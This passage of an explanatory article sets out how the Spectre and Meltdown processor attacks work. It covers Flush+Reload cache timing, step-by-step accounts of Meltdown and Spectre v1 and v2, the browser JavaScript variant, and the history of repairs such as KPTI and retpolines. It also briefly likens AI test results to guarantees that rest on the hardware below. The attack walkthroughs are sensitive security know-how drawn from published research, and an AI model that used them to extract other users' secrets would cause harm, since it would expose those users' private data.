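# Spectre, Meltdown and safety guarantees that depend on a lower layer

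## How software guarantees depend on the hardware beneath

Spectre and Meltdown are two families of attack on computer processors that several research teams disclosed in January 2018. Either lets a program obtain data that the computer should keep from it, such as a password in the memory of another program or of the operating system. Neither needs a mistake in the software under attack. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *Meltdown*, trace the root cause of that attack to the hardware, and Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, mounted theirs on Intel, AMD and ARM-based chips. Operating systems, web browsers and even some programs backed by mathematical proofs had relied on an incomplete picture of the processor.

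Safety claims about AI systems also rely on simplifications. For instance, a laboratory tests a neural network on one set of machines and assumes the result holds wherever the network runs. How closely this resembles the hardware case depends on details, and the hardware case requires some background on how processors work.

### One description, many chips

A program runs as a list of simple instructions, such as adding two numbers, loading a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the list if a value is zero. The instruction set architecture, or ISA, is the published description of what each instruction does to memory and to the registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. Most commercial processors implement either the x86 or the ARM instruction set.

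In the early 1960s IBM sold four incompatible lines of computer, each with its own instructions and software. Its System/360 of 1964 replaced them with a family of machines, from cheap and slow to expensive and fast, that shared a single instruction set architecture (ISA). Hill, Masters and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities*, trace the industry's definition of correct hardware back to System/360. Under that definition, a computer is correct if its functional behaviour matches the ISA, however long each step takes. A few instruction sets now connect many millions of lines of software to scores of chip designs, so a programmer can write for all those chips without having seen any of them.

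A chip's microarchitecture is the way it carries out the instructions in its instruction set architecture (ISA). *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) uses a toy processor to show the difference. Its division unit takes 32 clock cycles (a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock, well under a billionth of a second on a modern chip), except when the divisor is 0 or 1, when it takes one cycle. The result is always the one the ISA specifies, but anyone who can time the division learns whether the divisor was one of those two values, which leaks information if the divisor is secret. A chip that spent 32 cycles on every division would implement the same ISA without this leak. Programmers can't tell the two chips apart from the ISA manual, and Reineke adds that vendors do not publish enough detail about their microarchitectures to settle such questions. A program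 that is safe on today's chips could also leak on a future chip that keeps every guarantee in the ISA.

The gap is visible in the formal definition of a correct chip, which Reineke takes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. The definition divides the chip's complete state into an architectural part, the registers and memory that the ISA describes, and a second part that holds everything else, such as the contents of caches and predictors. It also marks each clock cycle in which the chip finishes an instruction. The chip complies with the ISA if, from any starting state, the architectural parts at the marked cycles form exactly the sequence that the ISA prescribes, and the architectural part does not change in between. This version covers simple processors that finish at most one instruction per cycle. The condition does not restrict the number of cycles between two marks or the contents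 of the caches, so both could depend on a secret and the chip would still comply.

### Memory that each program has to itself

A computer holds many running programs, called processes, in one physical memory. The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, starts processes and allocates memory. It also separates each process's memory from the kernel's memory and from that of other processes. This separation is called process isolation.

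Operating systems use virtual memory to isolate processes from one another. The processor translates each address a process uses through a table that the kernel has prepared. The table maps blocks of virtual addresses (pages, commonly of 4 kilobytes) to places in physical memory. Each process has its own table, and when the kernel switches processes, it changes a special register to point to the new process's table. Ordinarily, a process cannot address another process's memory, because no entry in its table leads there.

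Page-table entries also carry permissions. According to Lipp and colleagues, operating systems in 2018 mapped the kernel's memory into every process's page table to make switching into the kernel and back quick. They relied on one permission bit, which Meltdown bypasses, to keep ordinary programs out of that region. On Linux and OS X, the region included a map of all physical memory, and therefore of everyone's data. The separation depended on the processor blocking any read that the bit forbids. Such a read raises an exception, which interrupts the program and passes control to the kernel.

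### What the time of a memory read gives away

Fetching a value from main memory can take a few hundred cycles. To reduce this delay, processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Caches store data in units called lines, typically 64 bytes long. Programs running on the same chip share some of these caches. Caching affects how soon a program gets a value but not the value itself, so the ISA leaves caches out.

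Yarom and Falkner (2013), in *Flush+Reload*, turned the difference in delay between cache and main memory into a precise way of spying on another program. The spy and the victim must share some memory, which operating systems routinely arrange by keeping one copy of a software library and letting every process that uses it read that copy. The spy flushes a chosen line out of all the caches, using an instruction open to ordinary programs, then waits briefly and times how long it takes to read the line. If the victim touched the line in the meantime, a copy is back in the cache and the read is fast. Otherwise the data must come from main memory and the read is slow.

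Reads from cache are much faster than reads from main memory. On an Intel desktop processor, Yarom and Falkner timed 100,000 of each. Virtually all reads from the nearest cache took 44 cycles, including timing overhead, while over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290 cycles and none took less than 200. A cache line that the victim has touched comes from a more distant, shared cache, which adds 22 to 39 cycles by Intel's figures, so they set the threshold between cached and uncached reads at 120 cycles. These timings vary with the machine.

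Learning which cache lines a program had touched was enough to take a private key from GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. Its decryption routine raised a number to a secret power by working through the bits of the exponent. For every bit it squared the running result, and if the bit was 1 it also multiplied. The code for both operations was in memory that the spy program shared with the victim, so the spy could detect the sequence of operations and work out the bits. From a single signature or decryption, it recovered on average 98.7% of the bits when both programs ran under one operating system, and 96.7% when they ran in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. These were laboratory runs on otherwise idle computers, so a busy server would be a harder target. The memory permissions worked correctly throughout, and the spy inferred the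 key without reading it from memory.

A side channel is an effect of a computation that reveals data in this way without being part of its output. The leak is even more direct when a secret determines which address a program reads. In one of Reineke's examples, a machine has 32-byte cache lines, so the lowest five bits of the address only select a position within a line. An attacker can work out the remaining bits by finding which line is in the cache.

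### Running ahead of the program

A processor that ran every instruction strictly in order would sit idle for hundreds of cycles whenever it needed data that was not in the cache. Modern processors instead use out-of-order execution, which starts any instruction whose inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are still waiting. Hill and colleagues report that Intel's Skylake processors can take on four new instructions every cycle and have up to 224 in progress at once. The processor holds the results in a buffer and makes them official, or "retires" them, in program order.

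A processor sometimes reaches a branch before it has the data that determines which instructions come next. For example, a program may check that an index lies within the bounds of a list before reading the entry, while the length of the list is still being fetched from memory. In speculative execution, the processor predicts the outcome from past outcomes instead of waiting, saves a checkpoint of its registers and continues down the predicted path. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the results; otherwise, it restores the checkpoint and takes the other path, losing about as much time as if it had waited. The processor also delays exceptions, so when an instruction that ran ahead attempts something forbidden, the processor raises the exception only if the instruction retires.

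After a processor discards a wrong guess, the registers and memory are as if the wrong path had never run, but any line that the discarded instructions fetched stays in the cache. He, Hu and Lee (2020), in *New Models for Understanding and Reasoning about Speculative Execution Attacks*, stress that this is speculation working correctly as defined, since the cache is not part of the state that the ISA describes and nothing obliged designers to restore it. Discarding wrong guesses looked sufficient because the visible result was always correct, and Kocher and colleagues write that people had assumed that speculation errors had no security implications. Spectre makes the processor guess wrongly and leave behind cache lines that depend on a secret.

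### Property P, given assumption A

A software guarantee is a claim that a property holds, given assumptions about the layer below. Process isolation, for example, guarantees that no process can learn the contents of another's memory. It assumes that the processor enforces the permissions in the page tables, and that a read the processor refuses or discards leaves no trace that a program can observe. If either assumption is false, isolation can fail even if the kernel developer makes no mistakes, because the developer does not control the processor.

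A guarantee of the form "if A, then P" is a conditional guarantee. The layer that its makers rely on without looking beneath it is an abstraction layer. If A turns out to be false, the proof of "if A, then P" remains valid but no longer supports P, which may be false or may still hold for some other reason.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019), Andrew Myers of Cornell University compared layers of this kind to contracts. A layer's specification describes the behaviours it may show, and the layer meets its contract if it shows only those. Before Spectre, Myers said, people generally thought such contracts were enough to enforce security. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) explains that they are not, because where a specification permits several behaviours, a chip can choose between them according to a secret. If the ISA lets a processor respond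 to an interrupt, a signal from an outside device, at any of several points in a program, a chip could respond at once when a secret bit is 1 and a little later when it is 0. It would satisfy the specification and still reveal the bit. Timing is the largest such freedom, because the ISA permits any duration.

A chip can follow its specification exactly and still leak information. This is the main point of *Technical Perspective*, a short commentary on Spectre in *Communications of the ACM* by Mark Hill, a computer architect at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He traces the problem to abstraction, because any model of a physical thing leaves something out, whereas a theorem about matrices holds for every array of numbers. This does not fully explain why specifications lacked timing, since the industry chose to leave it out and can put it back. Lau and colleagues have proved, for a small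 processor, that its cycle-to-cycle timing depends only on events that its specification lists as public. But their proof does not cover power consumption or timing differences within a single cycle, so Hill's point still applies at a lower level.

Test results for neural networks have the same form. A network's weights are the stored numbers, learned in training, that determine what it computes. Its substrate is everything beneath the network's mathematical description that is needed to run it, including the number format, compiler, serving software, memory and chips. A test result for a model is a property P, and the assumption A is that the substrate in use computes the function that the testers examined.

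Some assumptions about hardware are better known than others because they are written down. HACL\*, a library of formally verified cryptographic code, relies on the stated assumption that a processor takes the same time to multiply two integers whatever their values. Lau and colleagues report that this is false on some ARM and i386 platforms, so the guarantee that depends on it does not hold there. Anyone who reads the assumption can check whether it is true of a given chip.

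Other assumptions about hardware are known but ignored, and side channels were treated this way for decades. Hill and colleagues recall a 1970s attack on TENEX, an early operating system that checked passwords letter by letter and stopped at the first mismatch. An attacker could place a guess across the boundary between two pages of memory, tell from the page faults whether the comparison had reached the next letter, and so find the password one letter at a time. The US Department of Defense raised concerns about side channels in its security criteria of 1983–85. Yet until 2018, Hill and colleagues write, many people, especially computer architects, considered them "at most a modest concern for the private sector". John Manferdelli, who moderated the panel at the National Academies workshop, said that companies would not slow their processors down for security, and that security is harder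 to measure than speed. Cryptographers, however, had taken side channels seriously for years and written their code to avoid them, so whether an assumption counts as ignored depends on the field.

According to Hill and colleagues, the design of speculative execution implicitly assumed that speculation would be a "black box" an attacker's code could not see into. Nobody seems to have noticed this assumption, though Yarom and Falkner came close in 2013. They warned that speculative execution on the victim's processor can access memory lines that the program itself never requested, and they advised attackers to filter out these false positives. Spectre later used such accesses to extract data.

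Nobody working at the software level saw the assumption fail, either. The failure was silent, meaning that the guarantee stopped holding without any error, crash or alarm at the level where it was made. The program's results are correct, so a check of results passes. The processor discards the instructions that did the damage, along with any exceptions they would have raised, and the attacker then only times reads of memory that it is allowed to read. Detecting a leak requires comparing runs that have the same public inputs but different secrets, and finding an observable difference that depends on the secrets, so a tester who examines the output of one run at a time will not find it. On their website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, the researchers who discovered the attacks say that a victim could "probably not" detect an exploit, because it leaves no traces in traditional log files. A clean log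 was therefore no evidence that nobody had used the attacks before January 2018.

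## Meltdown and the separation of programs from the kernel

Meltdown bypasses the single permission bit that operating systems relied on to protect the kernel's memory. They relied on that bit because keeping the kernel's memory out of each program's page table was slower.

### Why every page table included the kernel

Programs constantly call on the kernel, for example to read a file or send data over a network. Each such request, or system call, switches the processor from the program's code to the kernel's and back. If the kernel had its own page table, the processor would have to change tables twice per call. Looking up an address in a page table takes several memory reads, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). After a change of tables, the old translations no longer apply, and the processor has to flush them and look addresses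 up again. Lipp and colleagues explain in a 2020 article on Meltdown that operating systems put the kernel into every process's address space to avoid a flush at each switch.

The protection bit that makes this sharing possible first appeared in VMS, the operating system of the VAX computers. The processor permits reads of kernel pages only in privileged mode, which it enters on the way into the kernel and leaves on the way out. Hardware vendors recommended this design, and Lipp and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper, posted on 3 January 2018, that people considered it secure.

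The kernel also has to access ordinary programs' memory, for instance to fill a page with data from a disk. Linux and OS X did this through their map of all physical memory, in which physical address *p* appeared at virtual address *p* + *m* for some fixed *m*. A password in one program's memory therefore had two virtual addresses, one in that program's region and one in the kernel region of every process's page table. Any other program could refer to the kernel-region address, and its page table held a valid translation for it. Windows had no single map of this kind, but its kernel region mapped a large fraction of physical memory.

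### From a forbidden read to a cached page

Lipp and colleagues introduce the attack with a toy program that deliberately raises an exception. The next line of code, which the program should never reach, reads from a 256-page array at position *data* × 4,096, where *data* is a one-byte value. A page holds 4,096 bytes, so each of the 256 possible values selects a different page. Processors often fetch neighbouring cache lines in advance, but not across a page boundary, so this spacing prevents a read from one page from also loading data from another.

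The exception transfers control to the kernel, so by the rules of the instruction set the array read never happens. But the read does not depend on the instruction that raised the exception, so a processor that executes out of order may already have done it. The researchers set *data* to 84, ran the program, used the Flush+Reload technique to time a read from each of the 256 pages, and found that only page 84 was in the cache.

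That program leaks nothing secret, since it chose the value 84 itself. In the real attack the value comes from a forbidden read:

1. The attacker's program sets up an array of 256 pages and makes sure that none of it is in the cache.
2. It loads one byte from a kernel address into a register. The processor translates the address and fetches the byte. It also checks the permission bit, but on vulnerable chips it acts on a violation only when the load retires.
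3. Meanwhile, the next two instructions multiply the byte by 4,096 and read the array at that position, which brings one line of one page into the cache.
4. The load reaches retirement. The processor raises the exception and discards the contents of the registers that the load and the later instructions had written.
5. The program times a read from each of the 256 pages. The number of the fast page is the secret byte.

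The part that touches the secret is three machine instructions long. Step 3 must finish before step 4 for the attack to work. An exception would also normally end the program, but the attacker can get around this in several ways. The attacker can let a child process crash and inspect the cache from the parent process, or install a handler that catches the exception. Some Intel chips also supported transactions, groups of instructions that either all take effect or all fail. A forbidden read inside a transaction makes the transaction fail without raising an exception, so the kernel is not notified of the attempt.

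Timing a read from each of 256 pages takes far longer than the rest of the attack, so the researchers sent one bit at a time. This needs only one timed read per bit. The bit is 1 if the line is in the cache and 0 otherwise.

### What leaked, and how fast

Lipp and colleagues list twelve machines on which the attack worked: nine Intel laptops, desktops and workstations, two Intel cloud servers, and a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone. It worked on Linux kernels from version 2.6.32 to 4.13.0, on Windows 10 and on Android. On Windows, the leaked bytes matched what a kernel debugger showed at the same addresses. They also broke the isolation of containers, which are a way to host several customers cheaply on one machine with a shared kernel. From inside one container, they read the memory of another that they had set up.

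The first version of the paper gave a top speed of 503 KB/s with 0.02% of bytes wrong, or 123 KB/s when the program handled the exception instead of suppressing it. The published version repeats 503 KB/s in its introduction, but its detailed measurements go up to 582 KB/s. The speed depends mostly on where the secret is when the attack starts, as the averages show:

| Where the data was | Processor | Average speed | Wrong bytes |
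|---|---|---|---|
| Cache nearest the core | Core i7-8700K | 552.4 KB/s | 0.009% |
| Cache nearest the core | Core i7-6700K | 515.5 KB/s | 0.003% |
| Cache nearest the core | Xeon E5-1630 | 466.3 KB/s | 11.59% |
| Shared cache only | Core i7-6700K | 12.4 KB/s | 0.02% at best |
| Main memory only | Most systems | under 10 bytes/s | not given |
| Main memory, with prefetching tricks | Not given | 3.2 KB/s | not given |

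At the top speed, copying 8 GB of memory would take about four hours. At 3.2 KB/s it would take a month, so an attacker would want to know where to look. In their 2020 article, Lipp and colleagues demonstrated such a search on VeraCrypt, a free disk-encryption program that keeps its key in main memory while in use. They found the kernel by looking for a known piece of text, followed its list of running processes to VeraCrypt's entry, and used that process's page table to locate the key. VeraCrypt could not defend itself, because any program that keeps a key in memory relies on isolation to protect it.

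### Chips that resisted the attack

Intel and AMD processors run the same x86 programs, but Lipp and colleagues could not mount Meltdown on any AMD chip they tried, nor on most ARM cores. Their toy program did work on AMD and ARM, which means these chips also continue past a faulting instruction. The first version of the paper therefore left open whether the chips were safe or whether the attack "might simply be too slow" to win the race against the exception.

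A failed attack is weak evidence that a processor is safe. In July 2017 Anders Fogh, later a co-author of the Meltdown paper, published a negative result of his own after trying to read kernel memory from an ordinary program. By the time the paper was formally published, AMD had stated that architectural differences protected its processors. The researchers offered a likely explanation, that some chips may begin a load only after checking the permission bit, but they could not confirm it because manufacturers do not document such details. ARM reported that its Cortex-A75, which the researchers had not been able to obtain, was vulnerable. The 2020 article lists most Intel processors, all IBM Power processors and some Apple and Samsung cores as vulnerable, and AMD's processors as not vulnerable.

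The researchers were also unsure how the attack reached data that was not in any cache. They suspected that it read from small buffers that hold cache lines arriving from memory, and left the question to future work.

### A repair written for another problem

The most widely used defence against Meltdown began as a fix for a weaker attack. Many kernels load at a random address each time the computer starts, which is called kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR). This makes bugs in the kernel harder to exploit because the attacker does not know the kernel's location. By 2017 researchers had published several ways to find that location by timing how the hardware responded to addresses in the shared mapping. In *x86_64*, a message to the Linux developers, Gruss (2017) wrote that KASLR on 64-bit x86 was "basically considered dead" by many researchers. In *KASLR is Dead*, Gruss, Lipp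 and colleagues proposed a system named KAISER to restore KASLR's protection.

KAISER gives each process two page tables. While the program runs, the processor uses a table that maps the program's own memory and only the few kernel pages that x86 requires, such as those for handling interrupts. The processor switches to a full table when it enters the kernel and switches back when it leaves. A program can then learn little about the kernel's location by timing, because its own table has almost no entries for the kernel.

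The KAISER patch also stops Meltdown, though Lipp and colleagues call this protection inadvertent. When the attacker's program tries to load a byte from a kernel address, the processor finds no translation in the current page table and so has no physical address to fetch from. Lipp and colleagues tested a Linux kernel with the patch and found no leak of kernel or physical memory. A few kilobytes of kernel memory remain readable. They hold no passwords or keys, but they may contain an address from which an attacker could work out where the rest of the kernel is.

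Hansen (2017) of Intel posted a developed version of the patch in *KAISER* on 31 October 2017, two months before Meltdown became public, and described it as a countermeasure against attacks on kernel addresses. Linux adopted it as kernel page-table isolation (KPTI). Microsoft and Apple built their own versions, KVA Shadow and Double Map. Microsoft's does not protect the kernel's location against timing attacks, so it provides only the accidental benefit, protection against Meltdown. Canella, Schwarz and colleagues later found in *KASLR* that 32-bit x86 operating systems were still broadly unpatched, and carried out Meltdown attacks on them from JavaScript, the language of web pages.

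### What the repair cost

KPTI slows down every system call and interrupt, because the processor changes page tables when it enters the kernel and again when it leaves. The slowdown is therefore small for a program that rarely calls the kernel and larger for one that makes many small requests.

Gruss's group had measured an overhead of less than 1% for KAISER. When Richard Weinberger asked about this figure on the kernel mailing list in May 2017, Gruss confirmed it only for very recent Intel Skylake processors and said the low overhead had surprised his group too. The inventors' own measurement on one generation of chips cannot be extended to older machines or to programs that call the kernel more often. Hansen's version added support for process-context identifiers, labels that let the TLB hold translations from several page tables at once, so that a switch no longer forces a flush. With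 them, he judged the overhead "very reasonable for a wide variety of use cases". Looking back in 2020, Lipp and colleagues wrote that the software repairs had significantly reduced performance, but they gave no figure.

The other options for existing processors were worse. Lipp and colleagues expected that turning off out-of-order execution would cause a devastating loss of speed. Making each load wait for its permission check would have slowed every read from memory. They thought a hardware change could have little effect on speed if it reserved half of the address range for the kernel, because the chip could then recognise a forbidden address without a lookup. Intel later built protection against Meltdown into its ninth-generation Core processors.

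Owners' machines ran slower because of the flaw until they replaced them. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2020) argue in *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* that such problems persist less because technical solutions are lacking than because vendors and users try to avoid the cost of fixing them.

### A check that worked as specified

Vulnerable processors checked permissions and enforced the result as the instruction set requires. The forbidden load raised an exception, and the secret byte never reached a register that the program could read. Lipp and colleagues accept that the instruction set allowed the exception to be delayed. Programs rarely try to read kernel addresses, and checking permissions in parallel with the load saves time. The specification did not cover the effects of instructions that ran between the load and the exception. Process isolation therefore depended on refused reads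 leaving no trace, which the instruction set never guaranteed.

One could still call this a design error in the vulnerable chips. AMD's processors run the same programs without the leak, so the instruction set did not require this design, although it allowed it.

Earlier cache attacks revealed only which cache lines a program touched, so careful programmers could defend against them. Meltdown reads the data itself. A cryptographic program that avoids every known side channel still has to keep its key in memory, and on an unpatched machine an attacker can use Meltdown to read it.

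Software could block the attack because the processor can fetch a forbidden byte only if the current page table translates its address, and the kernel writes the page tables. Operating system developers could therefore remove the translation without changing the chip or any application. The repaired kernel still depends on the hardware, but now on the assumption that a program cannot obtain data through an address that has no entry in its page table. Arm's engineers could also limit the slowdown. According to Arm's *Cache Speculation Side-channels* (2018), its Linux patches turn KPTI on only for processors that need it.

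KPTI does not stop Spectre, because a Spectre attacker causes a victim program to read its own memory through addresses that the program needs in its page table.

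## Spectre, software sandboxes and eight years of repairs

The simplest Spectre attack works on two lines of ordinary code, and those lines can be correct.

### Reading past a correct check

Kocher and colleagues give this example, which could sit in an operating system kernel or a cryptographic library:

```
if (x < array1_size)
    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

Someone outside the program supplies `x`. `array1` is a list of bytes, and `array1_size` is its length, say 16. The first line checks that `x` is a valid position in `array1`. The second line reads the byte at that position, multiplies it by 256, and uses the result as a position in another array, `array2`, which is large enough for all 256 values of a byte.

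Without the check, an attacker could read any byte of the program's memory by setting `x` to the distance between the start of `array1` and that byte. If `array1` starts at address 1,000 and a secret byte is at address 5,000, the attacker needs `x` = 4,000. The check rules this out, and the attack goes around it as follows:

1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of `x`. The branch predictor's record now favours the outcome "check passed".
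2. The attacker gets `array1_size` and `array2` out of the cache, for instance by reading a large amount of unrelated memory. The secret byte should still be in the cache, as it will be if the victim has just used it.
3. The attacker calls the code with `x` = 4,000. The processor has to fetch `array1_size` from main memory before it can evaluate the check. It predicts that the check will pass and carries on.
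4. It reads `array1[4000]`, which is the secret byte. Suppose the byte is 65, the code for the letter A. The processor multiplies it by 256 and requests position 16,640 of `array2`.
5. The value of `array1_size` arrives. Since 4,000 is not less than 16, the processor restores its registers and skips the second line. The piece of `array2` that it requested stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read at each multiple of 256 in `array2`. Only position 16,640 is fast, so the byte is 65.

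An attacker without access to `array2` can instead call the same code again with a valid `x` and time the call, which tends to be faster if the byte at that position equals the secret.

A demonstration program in C read data at about 10 KB/s on a Surface Pro 3 tablet. On the same machine, the attack still worked with up to 188 simple instructions between the check and the read. A reviewer would find nothing to correct in the code, because under the rules of the instruction set it never reads outside `array1`.

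### Steering a jump in another program

An indirect branch is an instruction that jumps to an address held in a register or in memory. Programs use one whenever they call a function through a pointer. Since the target can be almost anywhere, the processor predicts it from a table of recent jumps, the branch target buffer (BTB).

On the chips that Kocher and colleagues tested, programs shared this table, and predictions did not seem to depend on which process had made a jump. An attacker's program could therefore jump repeatedly to an address in its own memory, and the processor would then speculatively jump to the same address in the victim's memory. The contents of that address in the attacker's program did not matter. The attacker picks an address where the victim's memory holds a "gadget", a short run of existing instructions that happens to read memory and leave a trace of what it read.

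To test this, the researchers wrote a small Windows program that hashed a secret key together with the first bytes of a file. When the program called the system's `Sleep` function, two registers held data from the file. The researchers searched the system libraries for a suitable gadget and found several, including a two-instruction one in a library present in both Windows 8 and Windows 10. By choosing the file's contents, the attacker controlled which address the gadget read and could work through the victim's memory. The victim program made no out-of-bounds reads, even speculatively, until the attacker trained the predictor.

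These tests used 32-bit programs on Windows 8. The first version of the paper included no tests of attacks on the kernel, but the researchers thought such attacks were possible, and later work confirmed this. Security researchers now call the bounds-check attack Spectre v1 and the indirect-branch attack Spectre v2.

### Five protections with one assumption

Kocher and colleagues list the security mechanisms whose assumptions speculative execution violates: process separation, static analysis, containers, just-in-time compilation, and countermeasures to cache-timing attacks.

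Spectre defeats process separation and containers because an attacker in one process or container can train a predictor that a victim in another then uses. Static analysis automatically examines a program's code to show that no path through it does something forbidden, but it does not cover the paths that a processor follows speculatively and the program's logic excludes. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates code into machine instructions while the program runs, adds bounds checks like the one above to keep untrusted code inside a sandbox. The processor speculates past these checks. Countermeasures to cache timing consist mainly of writing programs so that their memory accesses do not depend on secrets, but in a Spectre attack a gadget elsewhere in the program makes the secret-dependent access.

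Different people built these protections for different purposes, so the failure of one would not normally be much evidence about the others. But all of them relied on the assumption that a program could do only what the instruction set permits. The 2018 paper's experiments covered only process separation and a JIT-compiled sandbox. The case against the other three protections rests on the same reasoning, not a separate demonstration.

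### A web page that reads its browser's memory

The JIT experiment mattered most to ordinary users, because web browsers routinely run code from strangers. Kocher and colleagues wrote a JavaScript program that read private memory from the Google Chrome process running it. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, compiled the program correctly. The machine code compared the index with the array's length and branched away if the index was too large, but the processor speculated past that branch, as in the C example.

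JavaScript lacks the cache-flush instruction that the C version used, so the researchers' program read about 2,000 addresses, spaced 4,096 bytes apart, to push the relevant data out of the cache. The C version also used a precise clock, but Chrome deliberately reduced the precision of its clock to discourage timing attacks. The program therefore started a second thread that only counted down a number in shared memory, and used that number as a clock.

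A browser in 2018 could hold pages from several sites in one process and rely on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. A malicious page that could read all of the process's memory could read the other sites' data.

### Why a programming language cannot keep the secret

Google's engineers first tried to fix Spectre inside the JavaScript engine. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes the attempt and explains why they gave it up. The paper argues that speculative vulnerabilities "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on current hardware, and that no comprehensive software fix is known. The claim covers any language that relies on its own rules to stop one piece of code from reading another's data in the same address space (the memory that one process can address).

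Their argument starts with a general model of a chip. The model separates the states that the instruction set describes, a set called Σ, from the chip's complete states, as does the definition of a correct chip that Reineke uses. Many complete states can correspond to one state in Σ, for example, when the registers are identical but the caches differ.

If a program receives a bit *b* and then erases it, it ends in the same Σ state, φ, whether *b* was 0 or 1. The chip states that correspond to φ can still fall into two separate groups, one for each value of *b*, for example because the program loaded a line into the cache only when *b* was 1. The bit is then gone from the registers and memory but remains in the chip, even without a bug.

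To recover the bit, a program must measure something about the hidden state, and a clock is enough. Mcilroy and colleagues define a clock as a function *C* of the number of steps *n* that the chip has taken. It starts at zero, never runs backwards, and stays within a fixed distance *B* of a straight line, so that |*C*(*n*) − *rn*| ≤ *B* for some rate *r* above zero. *B* can be large, which allows very crude clocks, but it does not grow. If a program can repeat a small time difference often enough, the total will eventually exceed *B*. The researchers describe a way to amplify timing differences until a clock of any resolution can detect them. Making the browser's clock less precise can therefore slow an attack but cannot rule it out.

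Earlier side channels revealed information only about computations that a program actually carried out. Speculation removes that limit because the attacker's own code can start a read that the language forbids. Mcilroy and colleagues combined such reads with a side channel into what they call a universal read gadget, which lets untrusted code read everything in its address space, including data that no program is using at the time.

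The conclusion therefore requires that the secret and the hostile code share an address space, that the processor speculates past the checks the language inserts, that the discarded work changes something that affects timing, and that the hostile code can measure time. It also requires that no software repair can close all the routes without slowing programs unacceptably. Unlike the other conditions, this one rests on what the engineers had found by early 2019. They proved one defence against v1 correct in their model but could not find one that covered every variant. They were responsible for a very widely used browser and had good reason to prefer a repair to a redesign, so their failure to find one is fairly strong evidence, though not proof. The argument applies only to secrecy. The processor discards writes made during mistaken speculation, so a safe language still prevents one piece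 of code from corrupting another's data.

Chrome's engineers replaced the shared address space with process isolation, so a page that reads its entire process finds less data belonging to anyone else. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), a web page by the systems security group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, notes that Firefox has still not fully deployed equivalent isolation, and that pages in different tabs can end up in one address space. The Hacker News (2026) quotes researchers who tested DyPrIs, an intermediate isolation scheme that the cloud service Cloudflare Workers had in production, and found it "insufficient".

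Moving sites into separate processes protects them only if one process cannot read another's data, and Spectre v2 attacks that separation. Browser security therefore came to depend on repairs to the branch predictor.

### Retpolines, flushes and what defeated them

Kocher and colleagues wrote that makeshift fixes for particular processors were possible in some cases, but that sound solutions would need new processor designs and an instruction set that specifies what a chip may leak.

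To defend against v1, programmers and compilers add an instruction that halts speculation after a bounds check, or they mask the index so that a speculative read stays within the array. They have to decide where to add these defences, and the dangerous places are hard to recognise. Kirzner and Morrison (2021) showed that v1 does not require an array. Any mispredicted condition can make a program run speculatively with a value of the wrong type, such as an attacker's number where the code expects an address, and a compiler can introduce such a case into code whose source looks harmless.

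The best-known repair for v2 is the retpoline, which replaces indirect jumps with returns. When a program calls a function, the processor stores the return address in a small internal stack, the return stack buffer (RSB), and uses it to predict where the next return will go. A retpoline first makes a call that puts a harmless address on top of this stack, then executes the return. Any speculation goes to the harmless address, so the poisoned entry in the branch target buffer has no effect.

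This holds as long as the processor predicts returns from the RSB. The Retbleed attack showed that it sometimes does not. On Intel chips the RSB can run empty, and on AMD chips an entry in the branch target buffer can override it. Intel chips then needed extra code to refill the RSB, and AMD chips needed a different way of returning, which the next attack defeated.

Newer chips isolate predictions in hardware, so that entries made by user programs do not apply in the kernel. They also have a command, the indirect branch prediction barrier (IBPB), that is meant to erase all indirect predictions when the operating system switches from one process to another. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an attack between two processes that exploited a mistake in the microcode, the low-level program inside the chip, of Intel's Golden Cove and Raptor Cove designs. The mistake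 caused the barrier to leave some return predictions in place, so an operating system was exposed even if it issued the barrier at every right moment.

The table lists the assumptions behind some of the main v2 repairs. Except for the last row, it follows the history in *TONTOU*, a paper by Trujillo and Yan from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Repair | What it took for granted | What went wrong |
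|---|---|---|
| Retpoline | Predictions for returns come from the return stack | Retbleed: the stack runs empty (Intel) or the branch target buffer overrides it (AMD) |
| AMD's jmp2ret, one shared return with a cleaned table entry | Cleaning that entry on the way into the kernel is enough | Inception: false entries reach the return stack while the kernel runs |
| Intel's eIBRS, separate entries for user programs and kernel | Attackers need to plant their own entries | Branch History Injection: user programs influence which kernel entry the processor selects |
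| Clearing the branch history on entry to the kernel | Hostile history comes from outside the kernel | Training Solo: branches within the kernel mistrain one another |
| Barrier between processes (IBPB) | The barrier erases every indirect prediction | Faulty microcode keeps some predictions for returns |

Attacks inside the kernel were a large step, because the hardware repairs had concentrated on separating the kernel from everything else. In *Training Solo*, Wiebing and Giuffrida (2025) made the kernel's own code train the predictor against itself. VUSec's *Training Solo* page reports leaks of up to 17 KB/s on recent Intel chips. It also reports two hardware flaws, found during the work, that broke the separation altogether, including the separation between virtual machines and their host computer. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich attacked a similar boundary on AMD's chips. Their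 VMScape attack let a virtual machine read the memory of the host program that runs it, at 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 processor, and recover disk-encryption keys (Semiconductor Engineering, 2025).

Published criticisms of the v2 defences help explain why this went on for so long. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, of MIT and AMD, describe existing defences as often ad hoc and so closely fitted to one attack and one chip design that they fail to generalise. *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on a formally verified defence, mentions implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear models of the attacker and overly optimistic assumptions. The table supports the point about assumptions. In four of its five rows, the repair worked as its designers intended, but the attacker could still influence predictions through another part of the predictor. In the remaining row, the barrier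 itself did not work as intended.

Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues suggest focusing on how the hijacked code reaches the secret, since all v2 attacks need a way to do this. A defence that blocks it would not depend on knowing every way to mislead a predictor.

### TONTOU: the gap between cleaning and use

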